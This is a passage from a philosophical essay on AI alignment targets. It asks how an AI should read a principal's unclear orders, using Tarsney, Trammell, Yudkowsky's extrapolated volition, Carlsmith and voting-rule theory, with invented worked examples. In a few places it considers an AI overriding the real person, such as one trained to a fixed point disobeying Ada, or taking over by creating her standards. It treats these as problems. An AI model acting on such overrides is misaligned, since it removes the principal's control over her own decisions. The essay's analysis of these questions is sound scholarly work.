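The three rules can disagree about the valley. Suppose the AI is 40 per cent confident that it should go by what Ada meant, 35 per cent by what she would want if fully informed, and 25 per cent by what she would want after long reflection. Suppose also that both the informed Ada and the reflective Ada would prefer the meadow.

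| Act | Worth if the AI should go by what Ada meant (40%) | Worth if it should go by an idealized Ada (60%) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replant all the slopes | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Buy the whole meadow | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Replant half the slopes and buy half the meadow | 7 | 7 | 7 |

My Favorite Theory selects the slopes, because what Ada meant is the most probable single standard. My Favorite Option selects the meadow, which has a 60 per cent chance of being the right choice. The third rule selects half of each, although no version of Ada ranks that first. If the AI doesn't know which of these rules to follow, it needs another rule to choose among them, and it may be unsure about that one too.

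Tarsney uses this regress to argue against *internalism*, the view that a norm applies to an agent only if she believes it, or believes what it requires of her, to a sufficient degree. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An act is permissible for an agent only if some true norm that applies to her permits it.
2. If internalism is true, a norm that she doubts doesn't apply to her until a higher norm has taken account of the doubt.
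3. A reasonable agent has at least a little doubt at every level about whether any given act is permissible.
4. So if internalism is true, nothing is ever permissible for her.

That conclusion is absurd, so at least one norm must bind agents whatever they believe about it. He calls this view *externalism*. Under internalism, nobody may use a norm until she has dealt with her doubts about it, which is the earlier claim *Required* applied to norms instead of answers.

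The argument concerns agents who can do any amount of reasoning instantly and without effort, but who have no special insight into which moral principles are true. Tarsney thinks the conclusion also applies to ordinary people, because it would seem odd to him if only those less able to deal with all their doubts had to do so. A very capable AI lies somewhere between these agents and ordinary people.

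An internalist could reply that the levels eventually agree, which Philip Trammell has shown to happen under strong assumptions. Andrew Sepielli offers another reply, which distinguishes doubts that someone merely has from doubts that she feels. He has some doubt about what the strings on a guitar are, since he wouldn't bet his life on it, but he can play an A7 chord without hesitating. On a banjo he has to stop and think. Perhaps an agent may act on a norm as long as her doubts about it stay in the background. But Sepielli concedes that this explains how people manage to act and doesn't show that acting this way is safe. This matters for AI because training could easily produce a system that follows its default without hesitating, and the lack of hesitation would be no evidence that the default was good.

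Tarsney exempts only one norm from the agent's doubts, the *enkratic principle*. In its simplest form, the principle is that rationality requires people to do what they believe they ought to do. To cover people who aren't certain what they ought to do, he extends it to the rule about expected choiceworthiness. (He leans towards a different formula, but uses this one as a simple stand-in.) An AI that followed this rule would replant half the slopes and buy half the meadow, even if it suspected that My Favorite Theory was the better rule.

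Tarsney argues that rationality consists in responding properly to what one believes about one's reasons. On this view, it isn't arbitrary to take account of the AI's doubts about Ada and ignore its doubts about averaging. If the AI believes that Ada's informed wishes matter, that belief counts in favour of buying the meadow. The belief that My Favorite Theory is the correct account of rationality is about how to respond to reasons, not about whether there is any reason to plant the slopes. Tarsney allows that people may have reason to be rational, and his argument requires only that being rational and having reasons are different ideas.

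He also argues for externalism without appealing to a regress. Suppose a norm applies only to agents who are at least 50 per cent confident in what it requires. Someone who was 47 per cent confident that she was required to do something could then conclude with certainty that she wasn't, which is a strange way to become certain. An AI built on this pattern would also be dangerous, since it could escape any default by lowering its confidence in what the default requires to below 50 per cent.

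### Why not fix one reading?

Developers might prefer a blunter approach than averaging, in which they pick the reading they think is correct, perhaps what the speaker meant, and have the AI follow it whatever it comes to believe about the alternatives. The corresponding position in ethics is *first-order externalism*, on which the true moral principles bind everyone regardless of their beliefs. This approach also stops the regress, one level earlier than averaging does.

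Tarsney rejects it because it can require people to act against their own best judgment. If eating factory-farmed meat is permissible and slightly better for the eater, someone persuaded by strong arguments that it is seriously wrong ought to eat it anyway. A defender could answer that people who are certain of false principles deserve no better, so Tarsney relies mainly on a case from Abelard Podgorski in which the agent has made no mistake.

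In a version with Ada, she is out of reach. Before leaving, she told her builder whether to go by what she meant or by what she would want if fully informed, and her view settles which is right. The AI doesn't know what she told him and considers the two equally likely. It can pay the builder to go ahead, in which case he will either replant the slopes or buy the meadow, or it can do nothing, which is worth 0. If the AI should go by what Ada meant, planting is worth 1 and the meadow −2. If it should go by her informed wishes, planting is worth −2 and the meadow 1.

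An AI with the first reading fixed in it sees an even chance of 1 and −2:

½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −½

So it does nothing, and an AI with the other reading fixed in it gets the same result and does the same. But the builder is certain to do the right thing, because what he does depends on which reading is right. Paying him is worth 1 whatever Ada said. An AI that follows the enkratic principle considers the reading and the outcome together, so it pays him.

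Tarsney calls this objection all but decisive, though he notes that the philosopher Pamela Robinson disagrees. If he is right, developers have a reason to write a default that weighs different readings instead of always applying the same one. But this reason is weaker than it looks, because somebody has to supply the numbers for the weighing. In the table above, planting the slopes was worth 10 to the Ada who gave the order, and buying the meadow was worth 10 to the informed Ada. Nothing about Ada makes those two tens equal. Tarsney proposes putting all principles on one shared scale and treating doubts about how they compare as further uncertainty to average over. That is consistent, but the AI still needs probabilities for the possible comparisons, and Ada is unlikely to have any.

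A rule that developers have installed in an agent is also not necessarily a norm that binds it. An AI that tossed a coin between readings would stop asking questions too, so stopping doesn't show that the AI's rule is binding. The argument shows that it can be rational to follow *some* norm despite doubts about it, which removes one objection to defaults in general. It doesn't show that it is rational for the AI to follow the particular default its developers chose.

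### When the designers disagree

Tarsney's agent has only her own doubts to deal with, but a default for an AI comes from a group of people, who may each be sure of their view and still disagree. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three ways to handle a disagreement about what an AI should do. They are easiest to see in cases where only one fits.

Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. An AI planning their evening should treat their opinions as evidence about the cinema, and if it already knows that the cinema is closed, it can ignore Alice. Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. Neither is mistaken, so the AI should look for a fair compromise. Emma and Fred both love holidays, but Emma thinks they are morally obliged to give the money they would spend on them to charity, and Fred thinks they aren't.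 It isn't obvious what the AI should do in this case. It could treat their views as evidence of the moral truth, find a compromise between them, or apply a moral principle and largely ignore the details of their disagreement.

A dispute about how to read orders seems to be like Emma and Fred's. Suppose one of the AI's designers wants it to go by what people meant, and another wants it to go by what they would want on reflection. They could treat this as a factual matter and find out which default most commanders prefer. They could compromise, perhaps on a week of simulated reflection instead of ten years. Or they could apply a principle, such as choosing the default that people would agree to if they didn't know whether they would be the commander or live in the town. The designers may disagree about which approach to take, and about details such as what people would choose without knowing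 their position, and how much a hypothetical agreement should count when real people prefer something else. Robinson raises both of these doubts about hypothetical-agreement proposals for self-driving cars. She argues that the choice among the three approaches is best framed in terms of moral risk.

In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) argues that designers should avoid arbitrary choices when people disagree both about what an AI should decide and about which methods would produce good decisions. To avoid choosing arbitrarily between two defaults, designers need a method. If they disagree about methods, they need a way to choose one, and so on. She compares this to the regress that Tarsney tries to stop, and argues that existing strategies for stopping it end at points that are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. She defends a new strategy as better than these.

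Her two complaints are hard to avoid together. "Always take the words literally" is fairly easy to implement, but that is a poor reason to move 2,000 people. Tarsney's enkratic principle is much less arbitrary but much harder to implement, because the AI would need a probability for every reading of every order and a common scale for comparing their results. The law's "reasonable person" standard does better on both counts, but only because courts have spent centuries working out what it means. An AI told by default to "be reasonable" has already learned some of that meaning from human writing, which is probably enough for a request about groceries.

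### Somebody else's choice

One objection is that a default moves the choice from Ada to whoever wrote the default. The point of asking her was to avoid imposing an answer on her, and a default imposes one whenever she is silent or unclear.

Developers might try to escape the charge by asking thousands of people how strictly an AI should follow their orders and making the result the default. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that this only moves the moral choice, often to where it is harder to see. Somebody still has to decide whom to ask, how to measure their answers, and above all how to combine them.

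The dialysis patients described above show how much a default can depend on the way their answers are combined. If the default follows their most common answer, it allows no leeway to override instructions. If it follows the median patient, ranked from strictest to most permissive, it allows a little. If the designers hold a yes-or-no vote on allowing any leeway, 61 per cent vote yes, but the designers still have to decide how much. Each method is a reasonable way to combine the same 150 answers, and the patients didn't choose among them.

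Written principles have a similar problem. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. According to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a notice from their own research group, MINT, they argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, this method doesn't give enough reason to think a model's controversial outputs are likely to be correct, or make those outputs politically legitimate enough. Parliament can answer the objection about legitimacy better than a company can, because voters choose its members and a later Parliament can repeal the Interpretation Act. Ada has no vote at Anthropic or OpenAI, though she can read what they publish and switch to another company.

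The objection is correct, but it isn't a reason to do without a default. An AI whose developers wrote no rule for unclear orders would still act on them somehow, and how it acted would depend on accidents of its training that nobody chose or could look up. Ada can at least read a published default and object to it. How much she has to object to depends partly on whether she can change it.

### Overriding the default

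Suppose the AI's default is to go by what the commander meant, and she tells it, "From now on, take me literally." The AI has to interpret this sentence, and its only rule for doing so is the default she wants to replace, so it uses that default to work out what she meant by "literally". She probably wants it to stop improving on her orders about the valley, but not to take figures of speech at face value. When she says the next morning, "Drop everything and ring my doctor", the AI follows her override as the old default interprets it, and rings the doctor without cancelling the payments it was making for her.

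Both companies' rules have this feature. Anthropic lets the businesses that use Claude adjust its default behaviour, and lets users adjust it further within the limits those businesses set. It describes the adjustments as context that changes which action is best without changing the underlying norms. OpenAI distinguishes defaults that a user must override explicitly from those she can override implicitly, for example through her past behaviour. This division is useful, but the AI has to decide whether a remark of Ada's was explicit enough, and it does so by the company's standards. The Interpretation Act works the same way when a judge looks for a contrary intention.

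None of this restarts the regress, because the AI needs the default to read Ada's override but doesn't need another answer from her to use the default. However, a commander can never completely escape the influence of a default she didn't choose. In most cases she won't notice, because any sensible default would lead the AI to read her override the same way. For example, "Don't spend more than £500 without asking me" is hard to misread whichever default the AI starts from.

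Other overrides preserve the difference between defaults. If Ada gives the same order, to take her literally from now on, to a second AI whose developers built it to take words literally, it has nothing to change. When she tells it to drop everything and ring her doctor, it cancels the payments first. She can try saying, "Use your common sense", and if it has learned what people ordinarily count as common sense, taking those words literally may still bring it closer to the first AI. But if she says, "You know what I mean", it may take this as a statement about its knowledge, agree or disagree, and carry on as before.

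## Can the regress settle at a fixed point?

Two AIs with different defaults may still come to follow the same idealization procedure. Suppose one starts from what Ada would want if fully informed, and the other from what she would want after long reflection. Each works out which procedure its idealized version of Ada would choose, switches to that procedure, and repeats the process. If both reach the same procedure and stay with it, their different defaults don't affect the final result.

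The place where they stay is a *self-endorsing procedure*, one that Ada would choose once it had idealized her. Write f(P) for the procedure Ada would choose if procedure P had idealized her. P is self-endorsing if

f(P) = P

Mathematicians call such a P a fixed point of f. An AI that has reached one may as well stop asking, because it would always get the same answer. Frankfurt's careful calculator stopped for a similar reason, though she only believed that further checks would agree with her sum.

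For a fixed point to end the regress, a self-endorsing procedure has to exist. There should also be only one, or the AI will have to choose between several. And the AI's questions have to lead to it. These conditions are easy to confuse, but any of them can fail while another holds.

### Yudkowsky's clause

The best-known demand for a fixed point comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together, and should act where those wishes agree. The fixed-point demand is his further condition that the wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated".

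He means that the AI should consider only the desires a person would want it to consider. In his example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes because Fred would want it left out.

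The same treatment would remove Ada's evening spending, if she would want it removed. But it matters whether the actual Ada or an idealized one decides, and letting the idealized one decide leads back into Carlsmith's circle. Yudkowsky wants the procedure to be "consistent under reflection", so the desires that go into the idealized Ada have to be the ones she would let in. This is a fixed-point condition. Like an equation, such a condition can have one solution, none, or many, as x = x is true of every number.

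Carlsmith gives an example that behaves like x = x. Someone believes that a thing is good if she would believe it good with full information. Once she has full information, she asks whether pleasure is good. According to her theory, it is good if she now believes it is, but she finds that her belief depends on what the theory implies. She can make up her mind either way and be right. Likewise, if Ada answers every procedural question with "whatever my wiser self would choose", and her wiser self has the same habit, every procedure satisfies the clause and she has no reason to choose one over another.

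"One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," Yudkowsky writes, so the programmers have to supply an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure precise enough to run and good enough to answer the very hard question of which procedure people would want instead. It can then rewrite or replace itself. He leaves open whether different starting procedures would lead to the same place or fall into different "self-consistent attractors". If several endpoints were satisfactory, each the best by its own standard, he wouldn't mind which one humanity got, as long as it was a good place to live.

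That attitude is reasonable when the choice is between several good futures, but it is less comforting in the valley, where one endpoint may keep the dam and another remove it. Whoever wrote the initial dynamic would then have decided between them, perhaps without knowing it. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices could make a huge difference, and says that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

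He also wasn't writing about a lone commander. He thought it would be bad to start from the wishes of separate individuals, because the programmers would have to fix in advance, and permanently, how those wishes interact. An AI that obeys only Ada avoids that problem, but it also loses the check that other people's wishes would provide. A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, calls it a "weird goal" that involves recursion, and advises against giving it to the first very capable AI.

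A commenter in the online discussion *CEV-inspired models* described building a rough version, CEV-0, and asking it how to build CEV-1. The questions would include whether to go by what people say or what they do, and how to treat people who alter their own preferences to gain influence. CEV-1 would then answer the same questions to produce CEV-2, and so on. The commenter thought the series might settle, oscillate, or drift to something nobody would call reasonable, or that where it ends might depend on CEV-0. Most of these possibilities already appear in an example with two procedures and some arithmetic.

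### Two Adas and an average

Suppose the only candidate idealizations are full information and long reflection, and the AI divides its trust between them. The AI works out how each idealized Ada would divide that trust. The figures are invented.

| Who answers | Weight on information | Weight on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Ada idealized by full information | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ada idealized by long reflection | 0.2 | 0.8 |

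Each Ada favours the procedure that produced her, but sees something in the other. The AI averages their answers, counting each Ada in proportion to the weight her procedure has so far. If w is the current weight on information, then

new w = 0.7w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.5w

An AI that starts with information alone gives information a weight of w = 1. That weight falls to 0.7, then 0.55, then 0.475, halving its distance from 0.4 each time. An AI that starts with reflection alone has w = 0 and climbs through 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 towards the same 0.4. So there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated asking leads towards it from either side. The AI doesn't have to keep asking, because it can solve w = 0.2 + 0.5w in one step.

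The result is different if each idealized version of Ada endorses only the procedure that produced her. Suppose ten years of reflection leave her certain that reflection is the only method worth trusting, and full information leaves her just as certain about information. Then the new w always equals the old one, so every starting mix is a fixed point, and asking leaves the two AIs as far apart as their developers set them.

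Or suppose each version endorses only the other procedure. The informed Ada, overwhelmed with facts, wants time to think. The reflective Ada fears she has been brooding and wants more facts. Each round now replaces w with 1 − w, so an AI that starts with information alone switches to reflection, then back to information, and so on forever. The only fixed point is an even split, and an AI that starts anywhere else never reaches it. If w starts at 0.8, for example, it alternates between 0.8 and 0.2.

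The AI could notice the cycle, calculate the even split and adopt it, but neither Ada recommended that split. One wants only reflection and the other only information. Neither recommended 0.4 in the original example either, though their answers were closer together, with the informed Ada wanting 0.7 and the reflective Ada 0.2. The mixture is self-endorsing only if the average of two people's answers counts as the answer of one mixed person, which is an assumption about how to combine the answers.

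Averaging is also a procedure that somebody chose. The AI could instead switch each time to whichever procedure the current Ada likes best. The informed Ada gives information 0.7 and the reflective Ada gives reflection 0.8, so an AI that starts with either one stays there. The same opinions in the table now produce two fixed points, where averaging produced one. The AI could ask Ada which way of combining answers she prefers, but that would be another procedural question.

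The weights also don't determine what the AI should do. The informed Ada would keep the dam and the reflective Ada wouldn't, and removing 60 per cent of it isn't a workable compromise. So the AI needs a further rule for choosing an act based on the weights.

### When the levels are bound to converge

Philip Trammell's result offers a reply to Tarsney. Trammell considers an agent who is unsure how to act when outcomes are uncertain. Under one *decision theory*, she should value an act at the probability-weighted average of its possible results, while under another she should give extra weight to the worst result. She may be just as unsure how to weigh the two theories, how to choose among methods of weighing them, and so on.

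At each level, every theory takes the figures from the level below and gives the act a new figure. Trammell shows that each act ends up with one definite value if five conditions hold:

1. She gives credence to only finitely many theories.
2. Each theory is *complete*, so it gives a figure whatever the figures below are.
3. Each theory is *continuous*, so slightly different figures below never produce a very different figure above.
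4. She accepts the *Dominance Principle*. If the theories at some level disagree about what an act is worth, its worth for her lies strictly between their lowest and highest figures.
5. She accepts the *Analog Principle*, on which the correct theory is the same at every level.

When theories disagree, their figures cover a range. Dominance requires each level's range to lie inside the previous level's. The ranges could still keep shrinking without narrowing to a single figure, for example if their width approached a limit above zero. The continuity and Analog conditions rule this out.

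In one of Trammell's examples, an agent splits her credence equally between the averaging theory and a cautious theory, which takes the midpoint between the average and the worst possibility. She considers a gamble with an even chance of being worth 0 or 1.

| Level | Averaging theory | Cautious theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| 3 | 11/32 | 21/64 |

The figures on the left are always above 1/3 and those on the right always below it, but both converge to 1/3. If she could instead have something certainly worth 1/3, the two options would be equal. She would never find this out by going through the levels one by one, because the theories disagree at every level about which option is better, but she can work it out with a few lines of algebra. An infinite series of questions can therefore have an answer that a finite reasoner can find, provided she knows the rule that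 generates the series.

Dominance excludes what Trammell calls "stubborn" theories. One such theory values every act at its worst possible result, so it always stays at the bottom of the range. Suppose a gamble has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth 0, and the alternative is certainly worth 0.0001. Almost anyone would take the gamble. Now suppose the agent is 99 per cent confident in the averaging theory and 1 per cent confident in the worst-case theory. At the first level, the gamble is worth 0.99 under the averaging theory and 0 under the worst-case theory. At the second, the averaging theory averages those two figures, which gives 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. After n levels its value is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 0.0001 at level 917, so the agent ends up rejecting the gamble because of a theory she considered almost certainly wrong.

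If she also gives some credence to a theory that values every act at its best possible result, the range never shrinks. Trammell doesn't think he can rule out theories like this altogether, but he shows that the range can still close if, every so often, there is a level at which all the theories she credits allow compromise.

The same thing can happen to the two Adas. Suppose the informed Ada gives a weight of 0.99 to information and 0.01 to reflection, while the reflective Ada gives all the weight to reflection. Each round then multiplies the weight on information by 0.99, so it shrinks towards zero. Reflection ends up with all the weight because the reflective Ada gives none to information, which is not a good reason to favour reflection.

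### A person is not a hierarchy of theories

Trammell's conditions are much harder to meet when the levels are a person's answers. Ada's answers are incomplete if she leaves even one question unanswered. They probably aren't continuous either, since she may give opposite answers depending on whether the AI mentions the school or the trout first. There may also be infinitely many candidates, because she could reflect for any length of time and each length could count as a different idealization.

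Dominance can fail even when Ada is being reasonable. Suppose the AI tells the real Ada that her informed self would give information a weight of 0.7 and her reflective self would give it 0.2. Under Dominance, her own figure should fall between the two. But she might say 0.9 because she thinks both selves value thinking too much, or she might reject both procedures and tell the AI to ask her sister.

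The Analog Principle does no better. Trammell's agent holds all her views at once, and her view at level seven doesn't depend on having gone through the first six. But the questions change Ada. By the seventh, she has spent an afternoon on idealization procedures, which she had never heard of that morning, and she may be answering mainly to make the questions stop.

Her answers also lack a common scale, and an example from the philosopher William MacAskill shows why that matters. Act A is worth 4 with probability 5/23 and otherwise 0. Act B is worth 1 with probability 18/23 and otherwise 0. The agent has credence 18/23 in the averaging theory and 5/23 in a theory that averages the square root of each act's lead over the worse one. If the agent may rescale the figures after each level, one round swaps the two acts' figures, the next swaps them back, and this continues forever. Trammell replies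 that all the figures belong on one scale, so the agent may not rescale them separately between levels. That is a fair reply for theories defined on such a scale, but an answer like "I'd rather be calm than well informed" isn't measured on one.

Trammell can drop continuity and the Analog Principle by extending the levels beyond the infinite series 1, 2, 3 and so on. The resulting theorem is more general, but it doesn't suit a commander who has time for only twenty facts.

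The theorem may be more useful for the AI's own uncertainty about how to read Ada. Her developers could give the AI a finite set of complete and continuous rules, leave out any stubborn rules, and put everything on one scale. The AI could then treat what Ada says as evidence, and its uncertainty would settle. But the fixed point would depend on which rules the developers included, and so on their own choices about how to read Ada.

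In 1991, in work on people with limited ability to reason, the economist Barton Lipman took a different approach to the regress by treating further deliberation as one of the available options. In his hierarchy, an act is justified when the agent judges it at least as good as every alternative, including thinking more at any level, and when the judgements about that judgement agree. Ada's AI would therefore compare "replant the slopes now" with "ask q₃ first". The comparison can favour acting even though f has no fixed point in sight. However, the AI needs an estimate of what the answer to q₃ would be worth, and Ada hasn't supplied one.

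### Why self-endorsement is cheap

Suppose Ada's AI finds a single self-endorsing procedure that it reaches from every starting point. Carlsmith would still ask why that gives the procedure any authority. A person will tend to approve of whatever procedure shaped her values because, judged by those values, it did her a service. If someone brainwashed Carlsmith into caring only about paperclips, he could describe the experience afterward as "seeing the light". Similarly, if the electricity company played Ada recordings in praise of dams for ten years, she would end up recommending the recordings.

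Repeated averaging makes this worse, because brainwashing is stubborn in Trammell's sense. The brainwashed Ada gives all her weight to the recordings. Suppose every other version gives them 1 per cent, because they might contain a good argument. The recordings start with no weight, but they have more than half after 69 rounds and eventually have all of it. The other versions could prevent this only by giving the recordings exactly zero weight, which is hard to do if they are trying to be fair.

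Recordings made by a company with an interest in the dam are an easy case. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her sees the book as close to brainwashing. If she read it, she would think it had shown her a better way to live. Both views are stable, and the only difference in what she knows would be what it is like to have read the book.

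One way to strengthen the requirement is for the AI to insist that the *actual* Ada also approve of the result, after hearing what it is. This rules out the recordings and gives some protection to the person whose valley it is. Yudkowsky considered something similar for humanity, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he also worried about letting people in the past veto the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to the Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists, though glad that slavery had gone, would recoil from interracial marriage. Actual Ada might similarly refuse to be represented by a woman who cares about the townspeople, because she herself doesn't care about them yet. Her veto would then block one of the improvements that idealization was supposed to make. It would also make the final decision depend on her present attitudes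 again, with all the difficulties that brings.

Carlsmith, crediting a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman, considers a different test, which is to distrust any process that would have worked whatever its content. If the company could have used its recordings to make Ada hate dams just as easily, their success is no evidence in favor of dams. But many ordinary attachments arise in the same way. People love the town they grew up in, and would have loved another if they had grown up there. Ada loves this valley because it was hers, and if her parents had lived by the sea, she would be asking the AI to restore a beach. A test that rules out the recordings for this reason seems to rule out her order too. It also misses the novel, which it was meant to catch, because the novel works through its content and its author couldn't have substituted another message.

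Perhaps Ada should change in small steps, so that each version of her can understand and accept the next. Yudkowsky used a measure he called *distance*, which is short if a person would readily agree with an extrapolated wish once somebody explained it, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. He thought that very distant selves should have more power to stop things than to start them. Small steps would at least force a brainwasher to work slowly, but they can still add up to a large change. Carlsmith imagines how this might feel with a ghostly copy of himself that can travel anywhere, make further copies and eventually build a civilization, which then reports back on what it values. At first he would be strongly inclined to defer to the ghosts. As they become stranger, he still wishes them well but is less and less sure that their values have anything to do with his, though no single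 step is where they went wrong.

The AI could also look for agreement among many different routes. If Ada ends up endorsing the same procedure whether she begins with information, with reflection, in the cabin or in the rented room, a manipulator would have had to tamper with every route. This seems the most promising repair, and Carlsmith allows that people's idealized selves might converge. But he also imagines an idea so contagious that every version of him would catch it on the way to full information, and they would all agree for that reason.

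Looking too hard for agreement is risky in practice. Arbital suggests that if extrapolated wishes don't agree about anything, even wanting to stay alive, the designers have probably defined extrapolation badly and should rethink it. It also warns them not to try a dozen definitions until one gives an acceptable answer. The definition that passed would probably still have flaws, but they would be hidden. The commenter in *CEV-inspired models* similarly doubted that running sanity checks on every version in the series would be reliable. The checks might only express the designers' own biases, or the series might go mad in a way nobody had thought to check for.

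These repairs would catch crude brainwashing, and an AI that used them would be safer than one that relied on self-endorsement alone. But they rely mainly on separate standards, namely present approval, resistance to arbitrary persuasion, gradual change and broad agreement. These standards can conflict, and the condition f(P) = P doesn't determine how to rank them.

Even a fixed point that passed every test might not bind Ada. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self could turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that he could refuse to go along with such a self. What he would become under certain conditions is a fact about him, and he still has to decide what to do about it. If Ada learns that every route leads to a version of herself who would happily flood the town, she can tell the AI to ignore that version. An AI trained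 to stop at the fixed point would then have to disobey the real Ada.

### Rules for changing the rules

Societies face a version of this problem when they vote on how to vote. A group needs a rule for making decisions, and it needs a rule for choosing that rule. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1962. Later work on it is relevant to Ada if she has several parts or several idealized versions and the AI gives each of them a say.

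In 2000, the economist Semih Koray asked which rules for collective choice would always select themselves if a group used them to choose among rules. According to *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000), he found that only dictatorial rules do so once people's preferences can vary widely enough. A dictatorial rule always follows the preferences of one particular person. If Ada's versions are the voters, a rule that always picks itself would have to put one of them in charge, such as the Ada in the cabin. That would end the regress, but someone would first have to choose which version that should be.

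Barbera and Jackson require less. They call a rule *self-stable* if, under that rule, no alternative gets enough votes to replace it. The rule is already in place, so it doesn't have to win a contest against all the others. In their model, a group will vote on whether to make some change, and the rule is the number of votes the change needs. The members don't yet know which side they will be on, but each has some probability of favouring the change, and those who are more likely to favour it prefer a lower threshold.

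Even this weaker kind of fixed point may not exist. In one of their examples, three of five voters want the threshold to be 2 votes, one wants 3, and one wants 4. If the threshold is 3, the first three voters have enough votes to lower it to 2. If it is 2, the other two have enough to raise it to 3. If it is 4, four voters want to lower it, which is enough, and everyone wants to change a threshold of 1 or 5. So no threshold is self-stable, and the group could go back and forth between 2 and 3 indefinitely, like the two Adas who each preferred the other's procedure. In another example, with sixteen voters in two opposed camps, thresholds of 6, 12, 13 and 14 are all self-stable. Barbera and Jackson don't model how a group would arrive at one of these rather than another.

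Their remedy is what they call a *constitution*, which has one voting threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. The published version, *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), calls using the same rule for both "dangerously simplistic". With two rules, a self-stable arrangement always exists. For example, the group can decide ordinary matters by simple majority and require unanimity to change that rule. This is stable because at least one member wouldn't gain from a higher threshold and at least one wouldn't gain from a lower one.

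An arrangement can collapse if its second rule, the one for changing the first, is too weak. In California, local school bonds used to need a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority of voters statewide could change that requirement. In 2000 a ballot measure, Proposition 39, lowered it to 55 per cent. The measure passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, which wouldn't have been enough to pass a school bond under either the old or the new requirement.

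Ada's January rule about changes of mind had the same weakness, since a single sentence in June cancelled it. She could make the procedure harder to change by adding a clause, for instance that the AI may replace it only if she, her informed self and her reflective self all agree. The AI would then no longer have to switch procedures whenever somebody preferred a different one.

Barbera and Jackson mention in a footnote that one could add a rule for changing the amendment rule, then a rule for changing that. They stop at two rules by letting the second also govern all the higher levels. Ada's clause could likewise cover its own removal, which would then also take all three votes. She would still have to put the clause into words, and the AI would interpret them by whatever default it had at the time.

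The clause also makes the starting point matter more. Suppose two AIs adopt it, one starting from full information and the other from long reflection, and each idealized Ada votes for the procedure she favours. The first AI leaves the dam standing and buys the meadow. It can't switch to reflection without the vote of the informed Ada, who prefers information. The second AI starts buying houses from anyone willing to sell, and the reflective Ada won't vote to switch it to information. Both arrangements are stable, so the different starting points lead to different valleys forty years later, one with a lake and the other with a river.

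## What can the AI do while the question stays open?

The AI may never learn which idealization procedure Ada would settle on, or whether she would settle on one at all. It still has to do something, even if that is only to wait, but settling on a procedure is just one way to choose an act. If every procedure it takes seriously would permit the same act, the AI can go ahead with that act while the regress is unfinished.

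### Agreement without an ending

Carlsmith considers two ways of responding to the circles he describes. One is to hope for convergence, where the order in which Ada learns things makes no difference in the end, and beyond some point more thinking time and more layers of checking change nothing. He offers this as a possibility, without evidence. Trammell's theorem does guarantee convergence, but for theories on a shared scale, not for people.

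The other option is to tolerate the indeterminacy. Some people are bald, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Carlsmith's possible idealized selves may disagree about a lot, but he thinks none of the remotely plausible ones would want him to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats. He can therefore call those things mistakes without deciding which self to trust. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting procedure may all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly.

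Every version of Ada would presumably reject blowing up the dam at night while the town is asleep. Such agreement is very useful for ruling out disasters, but it doesn't settle what the AI should do about the valley.

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay discussed an argument for betting that the idealization procedures converge. On this argument, a person who sticks to her present convictions misses out if the procedures agree. If they disagree, no outcome has a better claim than the others, so she loses nothing by deferring to one of them. The reader rejected the second claim, because someone with firm convictions might give up something she considers worth fighting for in exchange for a fairly arbitrary result. This seems right, and it means the case for deferring can be stronger on some questions than on others, even for one person. Ada is firm about the river and has hardly thought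 about the townspeople, so she has more to gain from reflecting on them.

Carlsmith also warns against deferring to hypothetical selves forever, like the woman who had full information but still consulted her theory to find out whether pleasure was good. He writes that people like her "can only obey". He thinks people sometimes have to make a choice that creates a standard instead of trying to match one, and that they will have to do this along the way, not only once they have all the facts. They can take advice from their possible selves while deciding for themselves how much weight to give it.

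This advice is more for Ada than for her AI, which would be taking over if it created her standards for her. But the AI can let Ada decide what she could decide herself, instead of consulting imaginary versions of her. It can tell her that the woman in the cabin would take the dam down and the woman in the rented room wouldn't, and let her treat both as advisers. Ada might answer that she wants to see the river before deciding.

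### A learner that accepts correction at every level

In *Normativity* (2020), the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes that the machine keep learning, and stay uncertain, at every level of the regress. What a person should do depends on her goals, her beliefs, and the right way of turning both into a decision. There can be reasonable doubt about how to use any list of such inputs, and settling that doubt takes a further input one level up. Many approaches instead stop at a proxy, such as people's stated values or the values their behaviour reveals.

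The AI's teachers would give it several rough proxies for what they value, point out the flaws in each, and comment on how it reasons about those flaws. Ada could correct the AI's plan for the slopes, its habit of believing what she says in the evenings, or its way of deciding which of her habits are errors. The AI could later revise what it learned from any of these corrections.

Ada can't give corrections at infinitely many levels, so what the AI learns at one level has to carry over to others. Demski makes this point in a companion post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*. For example, if Ada teaches the AI that tiredness makes her careless about money, it should suspect that tiredness also makes her careless about procedures. Her correction would then help it with q₂ and q₃ even if it never asks them.

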